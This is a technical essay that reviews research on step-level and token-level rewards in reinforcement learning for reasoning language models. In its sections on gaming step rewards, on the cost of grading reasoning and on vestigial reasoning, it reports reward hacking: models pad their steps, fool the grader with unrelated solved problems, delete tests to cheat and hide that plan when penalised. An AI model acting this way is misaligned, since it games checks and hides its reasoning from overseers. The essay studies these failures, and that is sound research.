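$$\Delta_k=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\Big(J(\pi^*_j)-J(\mu\mid z_{0:j})\Big)\right]$$

J(π*_j) is the accuracy of the best strategy that could be trained from the same base model for a budget of j episodes. J(μ | z_{0:j}) is the model's accuracy when forced to answer from the episodes it has written so far. A model keeps regret low by answering easy questions early and getting steadily closer to the answer on hard ones. It can still explore, but exploration that never improves its answers increases regret.

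One study of a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 found that additional episodes of reasoning did not steadily improve its answers. On harder questions, sampling several chains with far fewer episodes each and taking the most common answer often worked better for the same amount of compute. An outcome reward does little to correct this, since it doesn't penalise unproductive reasoning in a chain that reaches the right answer.

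In models with 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters that were already trained for reasoning, the progress reward improved accuracy two to three times as much as GRPO did and was about 1.5 times as token-efficient. The accuracy figure is a ratio of gains, so it can be large even if both gains are small. In a separate experiment with Llama 3.1 models that Qu and colleagues had fine-tuned to backtrack, the progress reward was 1.6 to 1.7 times as token-efficient as GRPO. This is some evidence against Moonshot's concern, because the reward helped models that work by backtracking even though it gives false starts negative scores.

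### Paying only for new progress

The best-so-far rule appears in SWAP, a method for shortening reasoning that Li, Li and colleagues (2026) present in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. After each step, SWAP measures the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer, averaged over the answer's tokens. Writing this as ℓ_k after step k, the reward is

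$$\Delta_k=\max\Big(0,\ \ell_k-\max_{j<k}\ell_j\Big)$$

Comparing each step with all earlier steps prevents redundant later steps from receiving credit. SWAP applies its step rewards only to rollouts with a correct final answer, so a rollout with promising steps but a wrong final answer receives none.

SWAP scores mistakes lower than this formula suggests, because it normalises the rewards across the correct rollouts in a group. If the divisibility solution were the only correct rollout, its scores of 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.1 would become +0.58, −1.73, +0.58 and +0.58. The mistake's score of 0 is below average, so it becomes a penalty. SWAP then gives each step the sum of the normalised scores from that step to the end, so the mistake gets −0.58 and the correction gets +1.15.

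Any response longer than the median correct one in its group also receives a length penalty, which is divided among its steps. Each step's share is proportional to exp(−g/τ), where g is the ordinary change in log-probability, which can be negative, and τ controls how unequal the shares are. If we use the table's changes in value as g and set τ = 0.2, the mistake gets 65% of the penalty and the correction 5%. A check that changes nothing has g = 0, so it gets a larger share than any of the three useful steps but a smaller share than the mistake.

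On five mathematics benchmarks, SWAP shortened the average response of a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 from 9,775 tokens to 3,486, while average accuracy rose from 47.7% to 53.4%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, length fell from 8,283 tokens to 4,072 and accuracy rose from 64.2% to 66.8%. Much of the original text was evidently unnecessary. But SWAP was compared with models that had no further training, so part of the accuracy gain may come from the outcome reward. On the larger model, an existing method for controlling length did almost as well, reaching 66.7% with 4,573 tokens.

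An opposite rule gives no credit from the first failure onward. In *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to turn a worked solution into a series of smaller problems with checkable answers, ending with the original problem. The model in training answers them all in one response. If it gets only the third of four parts wrong, its rewards change from (1, 1, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 0, 0), so it can't earn reward for later parts without solving the earlier ones.

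In the divisibility solution, this rule would give no credit to anything after the total of 70, including the correct answer. It is less severe in practice because it scores answers to whole subproblems, and the model can revise its work before settling on each answer. The model can't gain reward by adding steps, because the number of subproblems is fixed beforehand. Across seven benchmarks, the method's average score was 4.1 points above GRPO's on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1.9 points above it on a 14-billion-parameter one. On three hard benchmarks, it also raised by 4.6 points the share of problems that the smaller model solved in at least one of 64 attempts. So a rule that gives no credit for late recovery can still widen the range of problems a model solves, provided it applies to large enough pieces of work.

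### How models game step rewards

A reward based on the share of correct steps invites padding, and Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, observed it during training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B against a language model that judged each step and then the whole solution without knowing the right answer. One of their reward formulas was

$$0.4\times\frac{k}{n}+0.6\times y$$

where k of the n steps are judged correct and y is 1 if the grader accepts the solution. The divisibility solution would earn 0.4 × 3/4 + 0.6 = 0.90. Adding 16 trivial but true steps would raise this to 0.98. The trained model found this trick. It solved one problem in 19 steps after 80 training steps and in 39 steps after 270, splitting simple additions into several calculations. Of the four formulas that the team compared, this one gave the lowest accuracy.

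Another formula caused the reverse problem. It gave each correct step in a K-step solution a reward of 1/K, then normalised the rewards of all steps in the group together. A correct step in a four-step solution earned 0.25, while a solution written as one step could earn 1. The model learned to put its entire solution inside a single pair of step tags.

The most accurate formula, called selective advantage, gives a step credit only when the verdict on the step matches the verdict on the whole solution. Correct steps in a successful solution get positive credit, wrong steps in a failed solution get negative credit, and all other steps get zero. A corrected mistake is therefore not penalized, as under the best-so-far rule. Average accuracy on MATH-500 and two years of the AIME was 44.0%, compared with 41.1% when every token received the overall verdict. But without a penalty on the number of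 steps, the solutions kept growing and the grader missed most of the errors in them, which largely defeated the purpose of selecting steps.

The grader could also give undeserved marks when there were no step rewards. When the team didn't enforce a strict answer format, models ended their responses with an unrelated problem they had already solved. The grader gave these responses full marks, while accuracy on the real problems fell almost to zero. With the format enforced, models trained only on the grader's overall verdict averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for models trained using a program that checked the final answer. The overall verdict gives every token the same credit, so step-level credit can't explain the improvement.

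Splitting or merging steps doesn't affect the total change in value, so neither formatting trick would work if the value were measured exactly. In practice, the value is estimated with a verifier or a handful of continuations, so a model can still learn to write text that makes the estimate too high.

### When no step reward helped

Step rewards can also fail without reward hacking. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen models of up to 3 billion parameters on puzzles that require many steps of deduction. Half of the puzzles lacked a necessary premise. In the arithmetic version, the correct answer to these was "Unknown".

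On the arithmetic puzzles, GRPO led all three models to answer "Unknown" every time, which scored exactly 50%. Once every rollout gives the same answer, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. Step rewards should help because they can differ between rollouts that end in the same answer.

The team divided the reasoning by sentences, by lines and by explicit tags. They scored the steps with a language model, by comparing intermediate values with the known ones, and by the uncertainty of the model's predictions. They tried both separating the step rewards from the outcome reward and blending the two. None of these designs gave a useful signal for any of the three models, on either the arithmetic puzzles or a set of logic puzzles. They report no scores for these attempts, so it is hard to tell whether some came closer than others. They attribute the failure to the difficulty of defining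 a good reward for each step, and note that any plausible reward was specific to one kind of puzzle.

Adding a worked solution to every group of rollouts raised Qwen3-1.7B from 50.0% to 99.3% on the arithmetic puzzles. In this case, it helped more than any attempt to score the model's own steps. A program produced the solutions by exploring every branch of a puzzle and leaving the correct path until last, so they showed the model a complete search, including dead ends.

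### Rewarding the reflection itself

A process reward can also target the moment when a model catches its own mistake. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *R2-Write* on open-ended writing, such as stories and research reports. They first compared existing models with and without a chain of thought. Thinking improved scores on two writing benchmarks by only 0.3–1.2%, but doubled or tripled accuracy on the 2025 AIME. The chains of thought for writing contained plenty of planning but almost no verification or backtracking.

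They therefore fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 3,000 examples of reflection and revision, then continued training with PPO. During PPO, a language model picks out each passage in which the model being trained identifies a problem in its draft and proposes a solution. The passage gets +1 if the problem is real, the proposed revision is sound and the revision appears in the final text. Otherwise it gets −1. The process reward is the average over these passages, and it counts only if the final text is at least as good as a reference text.

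Because the scores are averaged, extra reflection doesn't in itself raise the reward. Two useful reflections average 1, and adding a pointless one reduces the average to 1/3. However, the score doesn't depend on how the problem got into the draft, so a model could insert a mistake deliberately and get +1 for finding and fixing it. A reward based on the change in value would give a net of zero for inserting the mistake and then fixing it.

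The process reward raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on WritingBench from 82.2 to 83.8. It also improved results on research reports but made little difference in a third test. Liu and colleagues report that the reward substantially reduced redundant reflection. Rewarding reflection can therefore make a model reflect less, if the reward depends on whether each reflection was useful.

### The cost of grading the reasoning

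Grading the reasoning can make it less useful to people who read the chain of thought to find out how a model reached its answer. Rahman and colleagues' models changed the layout of their reasoning to suit the grader, spreading it over dozens of steps in one case and packing it into a single step in another. A model that loses reward for every visible mistake might similarly learn to leave its mistakes out of the text while still making them. In Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown runs, Qwen kept searching after it stopped writing down its judgements.

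Process rewards create this pressure to different degrees. Correctness scores and rewards for reflection depend on how a grader interprets the wording. Rewards based on changes in value depend on whether the text helps a model reach the answer, so an admission such as "this total is wrong" isn't penalized if it leads to a correction. But if a learned verifier estimates the value, some of the pressure returns, because its estimate can also depend on the wording.

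A program that checks only the final answer ignores the reasoning. Developers who need a language model as the judge can keep much of this separation between reward and reasoning by showing it only the answer. The answer reward in *R2-Write* works this way, comparing the finished text with a reference, while the process reward requires the judge to read the reasoning as well. But a judge that sees only the answer can't distinguish a sound solution from a lucky guess, or give credit for a well-judged correction.

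## Token-level credit and the length of the reasoning text

The reflective passages in a chain of thought may be useful search or padding that training never removed. Several research teams attribute the padding to uniform credit, which rewards a pointless "wait" as much as a useful step. If they are right, credit that distinguishes useful tokens from useless ones should shorten the text, but it might also remove search that the model needs.

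### Reasoning as a leftover of training

The online essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* compares much of a trained model's reasoning to a vestigial organ. Such text was correlated with success at some point in training, but the model no longer uses it to reach its answer. The author had expected reinforcement learning to make every token useful.

One of the essay's main examples is an experiment by Andy Arditi and colleagues, in which a model approved or rejected loan applications. The reward followed a simple rule that the model had to discover, such as approving Canadian applicants and rejecting Americans. The model learned to follow the rule, but it wrote irrelevant reasoning and didn't mention the rule.

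In the essay's explanation, some rollouts early in training approve a Canadian by chance, and the update reinforces whatever reasoning came before the decision. Meanwhile, the model learns to link nationality directly to the decision in the computation that produces the answer. Once it can do this, rollouts that mention nationality succeed no more often than rollouts that don't, so the reward does not train the model to start mentioning it or to drop the irrelevant reasoning.

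Arditi tested this by making the trained model answer without any reasoning. The model had followed the rule in 99.5% of cases when it could reason first, but did so in only 73.6% without reasoning, or 81.3% when the prompt no longer asked for an analysis. Arditi concludes that the model mostly didn't need its reasoning, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format.

That may be right, but errors rose from one case in 200 to about one in five even with the better prompt. The reasoning may still have partly determined the model's answers. As the essay mentions, the model could write a remark mainly about Canadians and then use it as a cue. Giving the model reasoning it had written about a different applicant would keep the format familiar and show whether the content mattered.

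### What keeps idle text in place

Trajectory-level credit and exact credit have the same average effect, so neither makes a remark more or less common if the remark doesn't change the model's chance of success. Something else must therefore explain why such remarks appear.

A remark that no longer affects the decision may have helped earlier in training. Arditi and colleagues also tried the odd rule of approving applicants whose net income is negative. A base model that discusses income will probably treat a high income as a reason to approve, which is wrong under this rule. A remark about the applicant's master's degree can keep the model from discussing income and so lead to the right decision. Suppose that, for an applicant with a negative income, the model makes this remark in 20% of rollouts, and approves 60% of the time with it and 40% of the time without it. The overall success rate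 is 44%, so the remark gets an average credit of +0.16 and leaving it out gets −0.04, which makes the remark more common. Once the model approves nearly all such applicants either way, the credit falls to about zero, and the remark stays at the frequency it had reached.

Arditi and colleagues' results fit this account. The model tended to mention an attribute more after training if using it had correlated with correct answers beforehand, and less if using it had correlated with wrong ones. The essay describes this as correlation without causation. But a model draws each token at random given the text so far, so if a remark correlates with success among rollouts that were identical up to that point, writing it must have made success more likely at the time.

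Reasoning text that doesn't affect the answer can also come from pretraining. If a base model double-checks a third of its easy answers to no effect, the reward on average neither strengthens nor weakens that habit, and a penalty for drifting from the base model helps to preserve it. A habit that helps on hard problems can also spread to easy ones through shared parameters.

The noise in uniform credit can either make an idle phrase common or eliminate it. Kou and colleagues' fine-tuned model stopped writing "Wait" during GRPO, so idle wording doesn't always persist under uniform credit.

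A length penalty would change this balance, because unnecessary text would then lower the reward. One commenter on the essay doubts that vestigial reasoning would survive outcome-only training with such a penalty. The author agrees that a penalty would probably fix the problem, but advises against it because the model might learn to hide reasoning in fewer, less readable tokens.

Other rewards can lengthen reasoning text that serves no purpose. The essay discusses an OpenAI experiment in which a model could cheat on programming tasks by deleting the tests. When trained on outcomes alone, the model briefly stated this plan and carried it out. When training also penalised visibly planning to cheat, the model wrote what looked like a long attempt at the problem before cheating. The author speculates that the model could stumble on unannounced cheating only at the end of a normal attempt, and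 that training then reinforced the whole sequence, including the attempt that no longer served any purpose.

### Steps that a model can do without

In *ThoughtFold*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) attribute overthinking to outcome-only training, which reinforces every step of a correct solution. Like Moonshot's argument about mistakes, this explanation leaves out failed rollouts, where the same kinds of steps lose credit. But their method measures how much of a correct solution a model can do without.

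The method starts from a correct chain of thought, divided into steps. It cuts steps off the end and makes the model answer immediately, using a binary search to find the shortest beginning that still gives the right answer. It then removes steps from the middle, starting with those that received the least attention when the model wrote its answer. If the answer is still right, training penalises the removed steps and rewards the model for going straight to the step that followed them. If the answer becomes wrong, training discourages that shortcut. The model is also trained with ordinary GRPO at the same time.

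The table gives averages over five mathematics and science benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond distillation | 64.6% | 10,234 |
| GRPO | 66.3% | 10,256 |
| Reinforcement learning with a length penalty | 64.2% | 4,987 |
| ThoughtFold | 67.4% | 4,496 |

GRPO left response length almost unchanged. This fits the analysis above, which predicts that text will mostly stay if it neither raises nor lowers the reward. If uniform credit actively reinforced redundant text, responses should have grown. The length penalty halved response length, even though it also scores whole rollouts. Identifying individual redundant steps shortened responses only slightly more, and its main advantage was that accuracy was about three points higher.

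The reduction in length also depended on the task. ThoughtFold shortened responses by 78% on graduate-level science questions but by only 40% on the 2025 AIME, so the model seems to have needed more of its text on hard mathematics.

A step that can be removed from a finished solution may still have helped the model find the answer. In the divisibility solution where the model tests its method on 1 to 10, the text still leads to 60 after the total of 70 and the test are removed. But the model may have thought of subtracting the overlap only because of the test. Pruning shows what the model needs to state the answer, which can be much less than what it needs to find it. The trained model's accuracy is better evidence, since that model has to find its answers with the shorter text.

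The same difficulty affects FlowTracer, the method Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) use in *How Does Reasoning Flow?* to find the tokens that matter. It traces attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, from the question through the reasoning to the model's own answer. Tokens on the main routes get extra weight in the update. To test FlowTracer's token scores, Dong and colleagues blocked attention to a fifth of the tokens in solutions to grade-school problems. Blocking the lowest-scoring fifth changed 15% of answers, compared with 30% for a random fifth and 46% for the highest-scoring fifth.

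Many of the highest-scoring tokens were punctuation marks, line breaks and mathematical symbols. Hypotheses that the model later abandons count as irrelevant branches, because little attention leads from them to the answer. An abandoned attempt would therefore get little credit or blame, even if it helped the model rule out a wrong approach.

### A model that rescores its own text

Self-distillation takes its token-level signal from the same model's opinion of its text once it has more information. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, present a version called SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization). For a failed rollout, it works as follows:

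1. The model answers a question, and a program finds the answer wrong.
2. The method puts feedback into a new prompt. This can be an error message from the program or a correct rollout from the same group.
3. The model reads the question and the feedback, then goes through its original response, giving a new probability for each token. It doesn't write a new response.
4. The method compares each new probability with the original one, and the update moves the model towards the new probabilities.

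The credit for a token is

$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,f,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}$$

where f is the feedback and the other symbols are as before. The credit is positive if the feedback makes the token more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. SDPO computes it for the likeliest alternatives at each position as well as for the token the model wrote, so it can directly promote a token that the model should have chosen.

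Suppose a failed rollout on the divisibility problem tests its method on the numbers 1 to 10, correctly decides to subtract the overlap, and then miscalculates 50 + 20 − 10 as 50. The probabilities below are invented to show how the signal differs from GRPO's. The GRPO column assumes that two of the eight rollouts in the group are correct.

| Token | Original probability | After seeing a correct solution | Self-distillation credit | GRPO credit |
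|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So" before a routine step | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.58 |
| "test" in "Let me test that" | 0.20 | 0.02 | −2.30 | −0.58 |
| "subtract" | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.41 | −0.58 |
| The wrong result, 50 | 0.30 | 0.01 | −3.40 | −0.58 |

The new signal penalises the error but not the routine word, and it rewards the sound idea of subtracting. But it also heavily penalises the test, which helped the original attempt, because a model that has just read a correct solution is unlikely to test the method.

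This penalty doesn't follow from scoring single tokens. Suppose the model could learn only that the rollout would succeed, and not how. By Bayes' rule, the credit would then be

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t,\ \text{success})}{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}=\log\frac{V_{t+1}}{V_t}$$

where V is the chance of success before and after the token. This is the change in value on a logarithmic scale. In the earlier example of a bad step and a recheck, the step that lowers the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.6 would get −0.29, and the recheck that raises it from 0.6 to 0.9 would get +0.41. Useful search would get positive credit. Showing the model a solution gives a different result because the model can now succeed by following that solution, without searching.

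### Shorter responses and fewer doubts

Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with GRPO on science questions and tool use, giving both the same training time. Across Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, SDPO reached 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, although GRPO did better in biology. SDPO's responses were less than a third as long, averaging 256 tokens with Qwen3-8B, compared with 821 for GRPO. On chemistry with Olmo3-7B, GRPO's responses were eleven times as long as SDPO's. The GRPO baseline didn't divide each rollout's contribution by its length, so the length bias can't explain the difference in response length.

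Hübotter and colleagues print one example, a multiple-choice question about how a molecule divides between oil and water. The GRPO model wrote 5,549 tokens, including 25 uses of "Wait", repeated one calculation four times, wrote that it was going in circles and chose the wrong option. Reflective wording largely disappeared from the SDPO model's response, which was 764 tokens long and reached the right answer. Hübotter and colleagues call much of the longer reasoning superficial and suggest that dense credit may explain why SDPO avoids it.

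Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found a much less favourable result in mathematics. They trained models on about 14,000 varied problems and tested them on competitions that weren't in the training data. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, GRPO raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%, while SDPO with full solutions reduced it by about 40%. They also counted how often ten words that express uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check", appeared in the models' output. GRPO increased the count for this model, while SDPO reduced it sharply.

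With Qwen3-8B in its long-reasoning mode, both methods reduced the number of these words, but only SDPO made the model perform clearly worse than the starting model on the unfamiliar problems. Evidently the model could do without some of its original expressions of doubt, but SDPO removed too many. With the long-reasoning mode off, GRPO made responses longer and more hesitant as accuracy rose, while SDPO made them shorter and improved accuracy more slowly.

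Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies to how varied the problems were. The chemistry questions fall into the same six types in training and testing. Hübotter and colleagues' programming experiment used the same 131 problems for both, with extra hidden tests for the final score. A model can learn a direct method for each familiar type and solve it without expressing doubt. To test this explanation, Kim and colleagues varied the number of mathematics problems in training from 1 to 512. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO even on the training problems. On unfamiliar problems, GRPO improved as the training set grew, while SDPO stayed below the starting model even with the full set.

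In another experiment, they trained a model with GRPO but gave each of the ten uncertainty words an advantage of −0.5 or lower, even in correct rollouts. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO. This suggests that losing these words, or the habits behind them, causes some of the drop in accuracy. A control run that penalised ten equally common but neutral words would show how much of the drop comes from distorting the updates in general.

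The result also differs from that of *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*, in which blocking similar words during generation left performance acceptable. A model can still reconsider using other words when one is blocked, but training against the word may weaken its tendency to reconsider at all.

### Using the rescoring only as a weight

SC-GRPO (self-conditioned GRPO) uses almost the same comparison but keeps the reward in charge of the direction of the update. Shan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Own Solutions*, show the model one of its own correct rollouts and measure how far this changes its predictions at each position of another rollout. If the size of the change is D, the ordinary GRPO advantage is multiplied by

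$$f(D)=\frac{D}{D+c}$$

where c is set so that about three-quarters of tokens get a weight below one half. In a correct rollout with an advantage of +1.73, a token with D = 3c gets +1.30, while a routine token with D = 0.01c gets about +0.02.

SC-GRPO treats search quite differently from SDPO. If the model decides to test its method at a point where seeing the solution would make a test much less likely, SDPO penalises the decision. SC-GRPO gives the decision a large weight and multiplies it by the advantage, which is positive if the rollout succeeds and negative if it fails. Because D depends on the model's predictions at a position and not on the token it then chose, the average update at each position has almost exactly the same direction as it would under exact credit, and only its size changes. Tests that raise the chance of success are reinforced, and the updates to idle tokens average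 zero with less noise.

Shan and colleagues report that SC-GRPO outperformed GRPO by 8.1% across five benchmarks in mathematics, programming and agent tasks. All runs in this comparison used Qwen3-8B with its long-reasoning mode off. Five variants trained to imitate the same informed model did worse than GRPO. Shan and colleagues argue that when a problem has several correct solutions, imitation draws the model towards an average of them, which may not work as a solution. The contrast also suggests that the rescoring is more useful for identifying where a choice matters than for deciding which choice to make. SC-GRPO's gains are in accuracy, so they don't show whether reflection increased.

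RREDCoT, which Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) present in a paper of the same name, shares out the reward for a chain of thought among its segments. It needs a reference solution, but it doesn't show that solution to the model. It measures how likely the model is to write the solution after each segment of its own reasoning. A segment's share is proportional to

$$\big[p(y^*\mid s_{k+1})-p(y^*\mid s_k)\big]+\big[p(u^*\mid s_{k+1})-p(u^*\mid s_k)\big]$$

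where y* is the correct answer, u* is the reference solution, and s_k and s_{k+1} are the question and reasoning before and after segment k. The first bracket measures whether the model has come closer to answering correctly at once, and the second whether it has come closer to the reference solution. A false start can get a negative share and its correction a large positive one, unlike under best-so-far rewards, where a false start gets nothing.

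Because the model hasn't read the solution, a test that helps it find the right method can get credit. But reasoning that would reach the answer by a different route from the reference solution may get little or no credit. Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates could become meaningless if a problem has several very different solutions. They also say the method doesn't suit problems without an informative solution path, such as constraint-satisfaction problems. These include cryptarithms, which rely heavily on search.

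A 4-billion-parameter model with responses of up to 25,000 tokens scored 90.8% on the 2024 AIME when trained with RREDCoT and 85.0% when trained with GRPO. RREDCoT scored higher on four of five benchmarks and slightly lower on the 2025 AIME. RREDCoT needed 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as GRPO for the same run, so the model could have trained for longer with GRPO on the same amount of compute.

### Finer credit or knowledge of the solution

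SDPO replaces uniform credit with credit for individual tokens, and it derives that credit from a model that has seen a solution. Either change could have removed the reflective text.

Kim and colleagues provide good evidence for the second explanation in an experiment without any training. They chose 100 problems that the R1-distilled model solved in one to four of eight attempts, and had it answer them with different amounts of help. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

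| What the model saw besides the question | Accuracy | Average tokens | Uncertainty words | Uncertainty words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A solution without its chain of thought | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution with its chain of thought | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

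When the model could see the full solution, it expressed uncertainty only a third as often per token, so the drop isn't just a result of writing less. This happened without any credit assignment. A short written solution barely changed either the length or the rate of expressed uncertainty, so seeing the final answer wasn't enough to produce the effect.

Training on such text has the same effect even when every token counts equally. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses that it had written with full solutions in view, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. When they instead used 800 correct responses that it had written without solutions, its accuracy was 51.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning weights useful and idle tokens equally, so token-level credit can't explain the difference. However, the responses written without solutions were about six times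 as long, so they also gave the model more text to learn from.

When the rescoring model in SDPO was given only the written solution, without the chain of thought, the reasoning text of the model in training shrank less and its accuracy fell less. Every token was still scored, so the amount of information clearly affects the result even when the scoring is equally detailed.

Hübotter and colleagues came close to the opposite comparison, which would vary the detail of the credit while keeping the information fixed. In one version of SDPO, they averaged the credit over each response, so every token got the same amount. This version still beat GRPO on programming problems, and versions with finer credit did even better. But they compared accuracy, and counting checks and backtracks in the same versions would test the effect of finer credit on search much more directly. If the averaged version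 lost as much reflection as the token-level one, knowledge of the solution would be the likely cause of the loss. If it kept more, that would be some of the first direct evidence that uniform credit protects search.
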